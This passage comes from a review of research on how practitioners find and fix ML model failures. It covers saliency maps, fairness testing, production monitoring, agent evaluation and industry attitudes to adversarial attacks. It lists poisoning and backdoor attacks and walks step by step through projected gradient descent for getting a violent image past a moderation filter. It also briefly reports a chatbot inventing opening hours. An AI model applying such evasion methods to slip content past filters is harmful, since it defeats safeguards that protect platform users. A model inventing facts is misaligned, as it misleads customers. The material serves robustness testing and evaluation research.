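- building a separate model for two rooms that the main model confuses
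- writing a rule that changes an uncertain "dining room" to "kitchen" if the picture seems to contain an oven
- leaving the hardest cases to people

Retraining is a weak test of a guess about why a model fails, because the model may improve for other reasons. In the AdaVision experiment, ordinary pictures produced about half of the gain. A practitioner who adds 500 pictures of colourful kitchens and sees accuracy rise can't tell whether colour was the problem or the model just needed more pictures of kitchens. This may not matter for the current release, but the team won't know which bug it fixed, if any.

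### Four uses of saliency maps

Saliency maps were almost the only explanations that practitioners mentioned. They used them in four ways.

Some practitioners used the maps to find faults in the data, such as those that lead a model to rely on tables when it should detect a stove. The less experienced practitioners thought only of this use. Experts also used the general shape of the maps to judge whether a model was overfitting, which means memorising its training pictures instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. One expert took very small highlighted areas as a sign of overfitting. Others checked a random selection of maps as a last step before release. Most practitioners used the maps to communicate with clients and colleagues.

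To judge a heatmap by its general shape, people need to know what a normal one looks like, which experts said they had learned over the years. Nobody in the study checked whether their readings were right. They may be wrong, since Adebayo and colleagues found that some types of heatmap barely changed when they reset part of a model's weights. Another practitioner measured success by accuracy and then used explanations to show clients why the model worked. Heatmaps used this way justify a decision that has already been made, and people who see only a few convincing ones may trust the model too much.

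Practitioners in the study had adopted one kind of explanation but no specialised failure-discovery tool. The study's summary table states that they used none of the methods or tools from the research literature, and that the only one anyone mentioned was TensorBoard, a dashboard that plots how a model's training is going. This appears to conflict with their use of saliency maps, which also came out of research. But Balayn and colleagues list explanations separately, and by "methods and tools" they mean complete systems for finding or repairing failures, such as an interface for exploring a model's errors. In their discussion, they note that practitioners did use a few explanation methods and common development software.

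Balayn and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness, not to technical shortcomings in the tools. Practitioners had picked up their methods from colleagues, blog posts and earlier projects, and no course had taught them a process for handling failures. But awareness alone might not be enough. When the interviewers showed experienced practitioners unfamiliar types of explanation, only half could think of a use for them.

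### Deciding that a model is ready

None of the practitioners had a precise rule for when to stop looking for failures. One wanted more than 95% accuracy because blind users' safety was at stake. Another would aim for the highest accuracy possible. Some would compare the model with an existing one, or with how often people disagree about the same pictures, and others would let the client decide.

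High accuracy could also lead practitioners to stop looking for other faults. One said that he no longer looked at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. This is risky because the horse classifier that relied on source tags also did very well in testing.

Experienced practitioners were more tolerant of mistakes that a person might also make, or where the model was nearly undecided between two rooms. Several wanted domain experts or future users to judge which mistakes were acceptable, but these people were often hard to reach.

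### When complaints reveal unfairness

A test set can reveal a failure only if it contains cases that trigger it. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when such cases are missing. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. They defined unfairness as any case where a system performs differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable.

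Interviewees often said their teams discovered serious unfairness only when customers complained or journalists wrote about it. A software engineer working on image classification said "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often found serious problems only after deployment. Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams searched for risks in advance.

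The interviews help explain why testing missed these problems. Teams test for the groups they think of, but the groups that matter depend on the product. For software that grades essays, the important difference may be between native and non-native speakers, and a team that checks only gender and ethnicity would miss it. Another team got complaints that its image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. A developer wanted to add pictures of Taiwanese celebrities, but nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

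Teams also lacked information about their users. Schools in the United States are often not allowed to share pupils' ethnicity or gender with software companies. A team that worked on automated hiring built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it because it was unreliable. One chatbot team ran user studies with eight or ten people at a time, too few to represent everyone.

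Preparing for failures did sometimes help teams find them. The developer who could not add the Taiwanese celebrities belonged to a team that discussed what might go wrong with its image captioner and designed a test set to check for those problems. Using this test set and no specialised tool, the team found that the model often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced the error to an imbalance in the training data.

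A single complaint doesn't show a team whether a mistake is isolated or part of a pattern. A product manager for a translation system wished for a tool that could produce a hundred more examples of the same problem, because colleagues would then accept that it needed solving. AdaTest, released a few years later, does something close to this for text.

The researchers recruited some interviewees by contacting teams whose products had already received bad press, so the interviews probably exaggerate how often teams learn of unfairness from the news. The survey reached more people, but it also spread through contacts and social media. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they had missed some. 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least "a lot" of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none.

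### Has fairness testing become routine?

In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found the same shift in fairness testing as in explanation. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for unfairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. Some discovered biases by chance, and some fairness assessments began as informal chats between colleagues. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, organisations might formally require fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

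Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures. Some companies have their own systems for fairness testing, and some developers test for fairness habitually. Teams more often consider bias while defining the problem, before they have a model. Researchers who study users now contribute to the tests. Practitioners also audit real products with fairness toolkits, free software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn that compares a model's results across groups.

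Some of this evidence comes from fairness specialists, whose companies would be expected to have procedures. The evidence shows that organised fairness testing exists in more places than in 2019, but not that most teams do it. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review, including recent ones, report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for responsible AI work.

This lack of expertise can make a routine test misleading. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often do not understand the difference between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison but includes only the people who merit one. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, that 40 of 100 in group B would, and that a lender approves exactly these 120 people:

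disparate impact: 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5  
equal opportunity: 100% approved in group A, 100% in group B

The disparate impact measure shows that group B is half as likely to get a loan, but the equal opportunity measure shows no difference in how the lender treats the two groups. A toolkit can't decide which comparison matters for this loan, so someone has to. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every measure in the toolkit without understanding them and tried to justify the model with the ones they picked.

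Companies have also become more organised about handling complaints. Recent studies describe teams that record user-reported incidents in internal databases and work with customer service staff to include them in formal audits. These reports still arrive after release, but they are less likely to get lost.

### What engineers learn after release

Besides unfairness, teams may discover other kinds of failure late. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers in 2021 and 2022. One of the engineers made the remark in the title. They worked on products such as self-driving cars, advertising and banking software.

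Many of their organisations released a new model in stages. It might run on test machines first, then serve a small group of customers, then a larger one, and finally everyone. Engineers reviewed the results by hand before each step. Larger groups send more requests, so rare failures are more likely to appear. If a model fails on one request in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance of seeing the failure in 100 requests, but it will almost certainly appear in 10,000.

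Teams measured more than accuracy during the stages of a release. One company released a model fully only if significantly more people subscribed to its product. This kind of measure keeps the team focused on whether the model is useful, but a model can increase subscriptions and still fail badly for a small group of users.

After full release, engineers at several companies took turns being on call, usually for a week or two. The engineer on duty opened a ticket for each user complaint or breakdown and wrote a report at the end of the shift. Automatic checks also monitored the data. One engineer described data that should have covered 50 US states but covered only 40.

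The checks produced many false alarms. If a team runs 300 checks a day and each gives a false alarm one day in a hundred, the engineer on call will get about three false alarms a day, even if the model is working perfectly. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said people typically ignored most of them. At another company, new colleagues panicked during their first two shifts, so they began by shadowing someone who knew the usual patterns. That company was also training a model to predict which alerts its engineers would act on.

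Teams often couldn't measure live accuracy directly because the correct answers arrived late. One engineer always waited at least two weeks for them, and sometimes they never came. Another company hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. When the answers arrived, a large gap between test accuracy and live accuracy was a sign of a bug.

Data leakage was a common cause of such gaps. It occurs when a model trains on information that it will not have in use. For example, a model that predicts late loan payments might learn from a column that records calls to debtors. Because the bank calls people after they miss a payment, the model would do very well in testing, but it would do much worse on new applicants, whom nobody has called yet.

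Most other bugs were unique to one team. One engineer forgot to remove apostrophes from text, and at another company the default value for missing data became corrupted. In a third case, someone swapped two variables in the training code. Accuracy stayed high, and a colleague noticed the mistake only by reading the code. The engineer who described it believed no test would have caught it.

### Filters in place of repairs

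When engineers found a failure in a live model, they often worked around it instead of looking for the bug. One engineer's model failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Retraining would have meant going through all the data and relabelling it, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. A customer service chatbot tended to invent opening hours, so its team blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time.

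Such filters help customers immediately, but they accumulate. Engineers at one company considered it too risky to remove old filters even after improving the model, because other parts of the system might depend on them. The filters also leave the bug in place, so similar failures may appear elsewhere. For example, the rule for the Egyptian president doesn't help with other leaders whose names have several spellings.

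Many teams used failures found after release to improve their tests. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed together once a week. Analysts then collected similar cases and added them to the test data, so the next version of the model had to handle them. This practice may be more valuable than any single fix, because the team checks for the same kind of failure before every later release.

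Shankar and colleagues asked engineers how they work but not about particular tools, so the study can't show how many used explanation software. The engineers could still learn a lot without it, from tickets, data checks, comparisons between customer groups and a close reading of the code.

### Teams that build on language models

Teams can eventually compare a loan model's prediction with the correct answer, but they may never have one for a language model's draft reply to a customer, since many different replies would be acceptable. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how teams deal with this problem in agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search or a company database. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had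 a system in use or on trial.

In 15 of the 20 interviews, the team had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one built a benchmark from scratch with experts, and four built theirs from existing material such as support tickets. The usual approach was to start with a small set of questions and trusted answers, then add cases from real use after an expert had reviewed them, much like the weekly queue in Shankar and colleagues' study.

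Teams had practical reasons for going without a benchmark. In regulated fields there was little public data, and teams could spend months collecting and labelling their own. An agent customised for each client would need a different benchmark each time. In insurance, an agent's mistake might become known only much later, through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. Programmers could check an agent's work more easily by running its code and seeing whether it passed its tests.

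The survey asked how people checked their agents' work, and respondents could choose several answers:

| Method | Share of 31 respondents |
|---|---|
| People check the output | 74% |
| A language model judges the output | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

Human checking was the most common method in the survey by Pan and colleagues, but only 31 people answered, and 23 of them (74%) used it. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams depend primarily on human evaluation, which the figures don't establish because respondents did not say which method they relied on most.

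Human checking was often part of the product. For example, one agent investigated faults in a computer system and proposed a fix, and an engineer decided whether to apply it. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These checks catch many failures before they do harm, but an engineer's correction helps the developers only if someone records it.

Updates to the underlying model also caused problems. Most teams used a language model from an outside company, and a newer version could disrupt the instructions and tests they had fitted to the old one, so one team kept older models running alongside newer ones. A model that did better on general benchmarks could therefore be worse for a particular product, and a team without its own benchmark might find this out from its users.

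Agents were changing quickly during the study, so Pan and colleagues recommend reading it as evidence of how teams approach the problem rather than as a fixed measure of how common each practice is. Participants came largely from the researchers' networks and from events for agent developers, so ordinary companies may test less than these teams do.

### Who checks the automated judge?

In the interviews, every team that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. Some teams had the judge rate its confidence in each response. They sent responses with low ratings to an expert and checked a random sample of those with high ratings.

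The random sample is important because a judge can be confidently wrong, but it catches few of these mistakes. Suppose the judge is confident about 10,000 responses and 1% of them are bad. An expert who reads 200 at random will find about two of the 100 bad ones. That is enough to show that the judge makes mistakes, but probably not what the mistakes have in common.

A smaller study suggests that human checks are less common when there is a lot of text to assess. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people about how they evaluate explanations that AI models write for their own answers. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were doctoral students and two were professors. Three of the nine had not evaluated such explanations and drew on similar work with summaries or translations.

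The five participants from industry said automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text. They needed results quickly, and human ratings were rarely feasible outside long-term research. Academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor typically had people rate a small part of the data and compared their ratings with the automated ones.

Interviewees found the resulting scores hard to interpret. One wanted the system to explain how it reached a score. Another said that "in practice, we do not inspect every example" and found the usual sampling unsatisfactory. A third trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement. People using SHAP charts also accepted whatever matched their expectations, which caused trouble.

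These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the finding that 74% reported human checks. Pan and colleagues asked about deployed agents, whose users often review each result, while Hossain and colleagues asked about evaluating thousands of texts at once. Five people from large companies can't represent industry as a whole.

Hossain and colleagues then built a tool for examining such scores, and their examples show how a score can mislead. The model in question answers multiple-choice questions about pictures and explains each answer. One of the scores, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the options:

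contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all answers

One question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The correct answer was that they compete, but the model answered that they help each other. Its explanation mentioned both ideas, so a second model rated the support for "help each other" at 0.915 and for "compete" at 0.995. The other options added almost nothing to the total, so contrastiveness was 0.915 ÷ 1.91 = 0.479. This middling score was a correct sign of a problem. Another score, which measures whether the explanation mentions the relevant things in the picture, was a perfect 1 because it mentioned both animals.

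In another case, the model wrongly said that two solutions had the same concentration, but its explanation scored a perfect 1 for contrastiveness, which measures only how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer. None of these scores measures faithfulness, because an explanation can fit the picture and the answer without describing how the model reached that answer.

Sixteen people, most of them doctoral students, tried the tool for ten minutes and a spreadsheet-like version for another ten. They reported an average of 2.4 possible problems when using the tool and 1.7 when using the spreadsheet-like version. The researchers did not check whether these were real problems, so the difference may partly reflect how easily the tool led people to suspicious-looking scores. Participants noticed faults in the scores, including cases where the contrastiveness calculation had removed the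 words that distinguished one answer from another.

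## Do teams test their models by attacking them?

In studies published between 2020 and 2026, few practitioners attacked their own models, and many did not know that anyone could attack a model. Exceptions included some companies in Bhatt and colleagues' 2020 interviews, which used adversarial examples to check quality, and some content-moderation teams. Most of the evidence comes from security researchers, who usually asked whether teams defended their models against criminals or competitors, so it is less informative about whether teams use attacks to find ordinary faults.

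Security researchers call their subject adversarial machine learning. It covers attacks on models and defences against them. Five attacks come up repeatedly, and a lender's model could face all of them:

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an application until the model approves it |
| Poisoning | Slips false repayment records into the training data |
| Backdoor | Plants records that teach the model to approve any application containing a secret trigger |
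| Model stealing | Sends in thousands of applications and trains a copy on the answers |
| Membership inference | Works out from the model's scores whether a person's record was in the training data |

Adversarial testing mostly uses evasion, so a team that worries only about model stealing has little reason to try it.

### What practitioners knew from 2020 to 2022

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and none were start-ups, so one would expect them to be better prepared than most.

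All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about malware and fraudulent emails. Many analysts assumed that the large companies behind popular machine learning software had already tested it against attacks.

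When asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. One engineer accepted that any system might be fooled, but wanted to know a system's "potential failure modes". Attacking the model is one way to find these, though the engineer did not mention doing so.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) is based on an online questionnaire that ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Participants were unpaid and mostly worked in Europe. They had responded to posts on sites such as LinkedIn and Reddit and knew from the introduction that the survey was about security, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the subject.

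Even so, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks in the questionnaire. About 65% said securing their models was important or very important, but they knew hardly any more about security than the others (a correlation of 0.07). Security knowledge was more closely related to years of experience (0.36).

Very few participants in Boenisch and colleagues' survey had used CleverHans, Foolbox or similar free software for generating adversarial examples. This suggests that few attack their own models, since using such software is the easiest way to start, though a team can manage without it. The survey also found that 10–20% of participants had implemented defences. Boenisch and colleagues write that these people had implemented an attack, for example to test a defence, but the questionnaire asked whether they had implemented solutions to prevent each attack.

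For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had refused to take part after assessing the risk. Participants drew their systems on a digital whiteboard and marked where someone might attack.

Five participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, including one at a healthcare company who could not see what anyone would gain by fooling its model. Several confused these attacks with ordinary computer security problems. When asked about evasion, one participant talked about who held the access keys, although an attacker may need only an input that fools the model.

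Nine participants believed they already had techniques that worked as defences. Some of these techniques were in place for other reasons. Three participants used explainable models, which can make an attack harder, but only one did so for that purpose. Bieringer and colleagues did not check whether any of the defences worked. The participants' beliefs also don't show that their teams had tested the defences, which they could do most directly by attacking their models.

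### How often do attacks happen?

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. They recruited participants through their own contacts, direct messages and online communities, including one for users of a toolbox for attacking and defending models. About 29% of participants reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning, probably a higher share than among practitioners in general.

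Twenty-four people (17%) said someone had got around one of their AI systems. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning, three by evasion and two by poisoning. In one poisoning case, workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Two of the evasion cases involved errors by self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Many of the other incidents were data breaches or ordinary security problems, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

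The survey also described evasion without naming it, and asked participants why it was or was not relevant to their work. The most common reasons were:

| Evasion is relevant because | Mentions | Evasion is irrelevant because | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It harms the model's performance | 11 | Attackers can't get at the data | 11 |
| It matters, but as an ordinary fault | 6 | It doesn't apply to this use | 10 |
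| It leads to wrong decisions | 4 | Nobody would have a motive | 7 |
| It is easy to do | 4 | A defence is in place | 4 |
| It is hard to defend against | 4 | It is hard to do | 3 |

The six people who regarded evasion as an ordinary fault came close to the idea behind attack-based diagnosis. One suggested that such a failure might be overfitting, which a developer can correct by changing how the model trains. Grosse and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that participants did not clearly separate security from safety. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but a developer can learn what is wrong with a model from the failure whether it is a security problem or a safety problem.

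The survey also asked which security measures each organisation used, and "security testing" was one of the options. This is the closest any of these surveys came to asking whether teams attack their models. The published results give only the number of measures each organisation had, not how many organisations chose testing. One participant mentioned seeing evasion and poisoning during a penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

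### Three barriers in 21 interviews

The fullest account of why teams neglect these attacks is *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing website Upwork and paid them $89 each for interviews that lasted 80 minutes on average. The advertisement did not mention security, which made the sample less likely to consist of people with a special interest in it. The interviewers also began by asking about people's work and how they learned new things. But people who look for freelance work may have less contact with a company's security staff than other employees do.

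Participants had one to 14 years' experience and worked on products such as sales forecasts, property valuations and automatic transcription. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence. Only one had tested a model's vulnerability to such attacks before release, and none monitored their live models for them. Mink and colleagues attribute this neglect to three kinds of barrier: a lack of exposure to the subject, difficulty assessing the risk, and the way companies organise their work.

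Several participants assumed that security had nothing to do with their models. They knew that training data could leak, but had not considered that an outsider might extract information from the finished model. One regarded computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields". Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which rarely included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and fraudulent emails.

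Three participants had learned about the attacks in master's courses. They could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in any detail. Others had come across the subject by chance in podcasts or blogs. Research papers contained more detail, but participants found them hard to understand and even harder to apply, and most had no colleague who could help.

Participants tested their models often, but used measures such as accuracy and F1, which can't show how easily someone could fool a model. The bank applicant in the opening example could get a loan by adding €7,200 to income and €4,800 to savings. If a second model also refused this applicant, but its decision boundary was 100 times closer in the same direction, an extra €72 of income and €48 of savings would be enough. An accuracy test would score the two refusals the same, but an attack would show that the second model is easier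 to fool for this applicant.

Some participants tried unusual inputs by hand, such as negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. One data scientist told colleagues to give the model any input they could, and offered "a treat if you can break the model". Mink and colleagues consider such tests unlikely to find the weaknesses that a calculated attack would exploit, which is a fair criticism of them as security checks. But the data scientist's colleagues were still deliberately trying to make the model fail, so the finding that only one person in 21 tested for attacks leaves out people who tried to break their models for other reasons.

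Participants who monitored live models mostly looked at accuracy or waited for customers to complain. One compared new data with data from a month earlier. This might reveal large-scale poisoning but would probably miss a single altered input.

Some participants knew about the attacks but misjudged the risk. One company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet. An attacker with that access can search for an adversarial example by watching how the outputs change, but the company's engineer believed that an attacker would need to get deep into its internal systems. A manager in banking trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, although clients could query the models and a dishonest client could extract data that way.

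An attack can enter through one team's work and cause damage in another's, as when one team collects a poisoned record and another trains a model on it. Participants often did not know what other teams did, and several had no contact with security specialists. Nobody had clear responsibility for protecting models, and participants suggested that it belonged to security staff, web developers or the company's owner.

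Deadlines left participants little time to learn about defences or build them. One participant estimated that a company would need three or four experts, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant said a bank would refuse to lose money that way. Testing doesn't reduce accuracy, because a team can attack a copy of the model and leave the original unchanged. It still takes time and knowledge, and none of the participants knew of the free tools that could have reduced the need for both.

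Only one participant, a data scientist who worked as a defence contractor and used classified military data, could recall a project that explicitly took these attacks into account. The contractor had colleagues who were experts in both security and machine learning, and said the team saw the attacks "all the time". Clients often did not ask for protection, so the team insisted on it. The team also had to persuade data suppliers that the threat was real.

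In this case the team knew about the attacks, had reason to expect them and employed people who could respond. One case can't show which of these mattered most. Mink and colleagues don't say whether the contractor was the participant who had implemented a defence or the one who had tested a model. They looked for reasons for the neglect, and 21 interviews can't establish how common each reason is.

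### Evidence published since

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the threat models behind six well-studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. Every attack could apply to some real use of AI, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they can seldom get from real systems.

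This supports the practitioners who dismissed evasion because outsiders could not get at their data, but it is a weaker objection to testing one's own model. Few criminals have a lender's training data and model weights, but the lender's engineers normally have both, unless the model comes from a supplier. The engineers may therefore find it easy to run attacks that would be unrealistic for a criminal.

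The most recent of these studies, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026), is weak evidence about current practice. It surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni message board, so at least some of the answers probably date from well before publication.

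Five of the 12 participants had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Those with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks, but a machine learning background made no detectable difference. With only 12 people, a few different answers could change this result. One participant recommended hiring attackers to try to break a system, but the study does not report how many participants' companies did so.

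Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two "capture the flag" puzzles, security exercises that reveal a hidden code when solved. In one, students had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it stopped recognising orders for a best-selling cookie. The study had advertised for people keen on security or such puzzles, and nearly all the students had done them before. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from these puzzles, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning.

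After the exercise, students were more positive about using puzzles to learn about machine learning. The professionals answered a different set of questions, so the study allows little direct comparison between industry and academia. The student result does suggest that the lack of exposure Mink and colleagues found among data scientists also affects people interested in security.

### When neglect is rational

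A team may be sensible to ignore these attacks. Testing takes money and staff that the team could use elsewhere, and attackers may have easier ways to cause harm. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title refers to the calculation that many research attacks use to find the most effective change to an input. They argue from three case studies and other evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the more sophisticated attacks.

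In the bank example, an applicant who wants to cheat doesn't need to calculate the shortest path to the decision boundary, because writing a much higher income on the form is easier. Checking payslips may protect the bank better than making its model more robust. A participant at a cybersecurity company told Bieringer and colleagues about criminals who had exploited gaps in AI systems, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning.

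The costs can be compared directly. Suppose that specialist testing would cost a lender €60,000 a year, and that it expects one serious attack on its model every 20 years, with losses of €400,000. The expected loss is then:

€400,000 ÷ 20 = €20,000 a year

Even if testing prevented every attack, the lender would spend €40,000 a year more than it saved.

The 2022 survey is consistent with teams matching their effort to the risk. About half of the participants rated their risk of an attack in the next year as low or very low, and few had experienced one. Organisations that had already suffered an incident, or expected one, tended to have more security measures, although having more measures may also lead organisations to notice more incidents.

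One problem with concluding that most neglect was rational is that the expected loss depends on how often attacks occur, and teams that don't look for attacks can't know this. None of the 21 participants in the 2023 interviews monitored for them. Mink and colleagues argue that reported cases may understate the true number of attacks. They cite known cases, such as attackers impersonating customers of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, by fooling its facial recognition system.

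The other problem is that many practitioners had not compared costs and risks, although neglecting the attacks may still have been the right policy. Nearly half of these 21 participants did not know about the attacks, and the engineer who thought that attackers needed internal access had misjudged how exposed the company was.

The argument is strongest for models that outsiders can't reach and have no reason to fool, such as a shop's internal sales forecast. It is much weaker for a fraud detector, because fraudsters profit whenever it fails and will keep trying to fool it.

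### Attacks without an attacker

The lender's calculation includes only the security benefit. If the same tests also revealed an ordinary fault in the model, and correcting it saved €50,000 a year in bad loans, the total benefit would be €70,000. That exceeds the €60,000 cost, although the security benefit alone does not. None of these studies asked practitioners to estimate this second benefit.

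Siva Kumar and colleagues explicitly limited their interviews to failures caused by a malicious attacker, leaving out ordinary failures, including adversarial examples that occur naturally. Boenisch and colleagues asked about preventive measures, Bieringer and colleagues about possible threats, and Mink and colleagues about obstacles to defence. These questions all concern security, so a team that says it has no attackers has not been asked whether attacks could reveal faults that affect its ordinary users.

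The healthcare participant who saw no reason for anyone to fool the company's model may well have been right, but a medical model can also fail without being attacked. Adebayo and colleagues deliberately made their X-ray models fail, as an attacker would, just by adding a tag to the image. The same failure could occur in a hospital if another department started using a similar tag.

Looking for ordinary faults would also change who is responsible for the work. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that protecting a model was the security programmer's job. An engineer would find it harder to say this about a model that misjudges ordinary customers, since the team that built the model is responsible for making its predictions correct. Some red teams at language model developers already look for harmful answers as well as security weaknesses.

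Practitioners would still have good reason to ask which attacks are worth running. Adding a tag to an X-ray imitates something that can happen in a hospital. Changing thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see may also reverse the model's diagnosis, but a scanner is unlikely to produce that exact pattern by accident. Before paying for such a test, the healthcare company would need evidence that the causes of the failures it finds also affect patients.

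## What have attacks told developers about their models?

The clearest accounts of attacks inside companies come from two content moderation organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 study. Engineers at both learned how much they had to change an input before their model got it wrong. The study does not report any specific fault they found this way, or any correction that followed. Later experiments came closer to diagnosing faults by using attacks that people can recognise, such as a traffic light pasted into a photograph.

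### The smallest change that gets a picture past a filter

The first organisation moderated pictures that people uploaded to several public platforms. Its researchers had built models to detect adult and violent content, and its quality-assurance engineers measured how far they would have to alter a picture before it escaped detection. They used a standard attack called projected gradient descent, which works like this:

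1. Start with a picture that the model correctly labels as violent.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error.
3. Move every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error.
4. If the result breaks a limit on what the attack may change, replace it with the nearest picture that respects the limit. This is the projection. For example, no pixel can be brighter than white.
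5. Run the model on the new picture. If it still detects violence, go back to step 2. If not, stop and record the distance from the original.

In symbols, each round calculates:

next picture = P(current picture + α × sign of the gradient)

Here α is the step size and P is the projection.

The bank's loan model from earlier illustrates the arithmetic with two inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The refused applicant is at (1, 1), with a score of −3. The score rises by 3 for each unit of income and by 4 for each unit of savings, so the attack increases both. With a step size of 0.1, each round adds 0.1 to both features and 0.7 to the score. After four rounds the score is −0.2, and after five it is 0.5, so the bank approves the loan. The applicant has moved 0.5 in each direction, a straight-line distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71.

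The shortest path to the decision boundary was only 0.6. The attack overshot because it moved both features equally and took large steps. With steps of 0.01, it would have stopped at 0.61. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance recorded by any attack of this type can be larger than the true minimum but never smaller. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

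When a team compares two models, the result can depend on the attack, because an attack may work well on one model and badly on the other. The result can also depend on the software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors.

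The engineers at the moderation company ran the attack on a random sample of test pictures and calculated the average distance, with a larger average meaning a more robust model. The score let them compare candidate models or a new version of a model with the old one. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) describes this measure, the average minimum distance, as one of the original definitions of adversarial robustness.

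### What the average hides

Suppose that a team tests two models on ten violent pictures. To get past model A, nine of the pictures need a change of 2.0 and one needs a change of only 0.1. To get past model B, every picture needs a change of 1.5. The averages are:

model A: (9 × 2.0 + 0.1) ÷ 10 = 1.81  
model B: 1.5

Model A wins, although a tiny change is enough to get one violent picture in ten past it. The median, another common summary, also favours model A, by 2.0 to 1.5. The weakness becomes visible only when the team asks how many pictures each model still detects as the permitted change grows:

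| Largest change allowed | Model A detects | Model B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% |

Neither model is better at every size of change. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting results across the whole range of sizes, because a ranking at one size can be misleading. When they varied the size of the permitted change for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, 17 of the models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

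The average distance is the area under this curve. Model A detects 100% of the pictures for changes up to 0.1 and 90% for the next 1.9, so the area is 0.1 × 1 + 1.9 × 0.9, which is again 1.81. McCoppin and colleagues propose counting only the part of the curve where the model is accurate enough to be useful. If a platform has to catch at least 95% of violent pictures, model A is useful only up to a change of 0.1, so its score drops to 0.1. Model B's score stays at 1.5, which is now much higher than model A's.

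A model's average accuracy under attack can also hide much lower accuracy in one category. *WAT* (2023) describes a model trained to resist attacks that was right on 46% of attacked pictures overall but only 23% in its worst category. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that the robustness of commercial moderation services also varies widely between kinds of harmful content.

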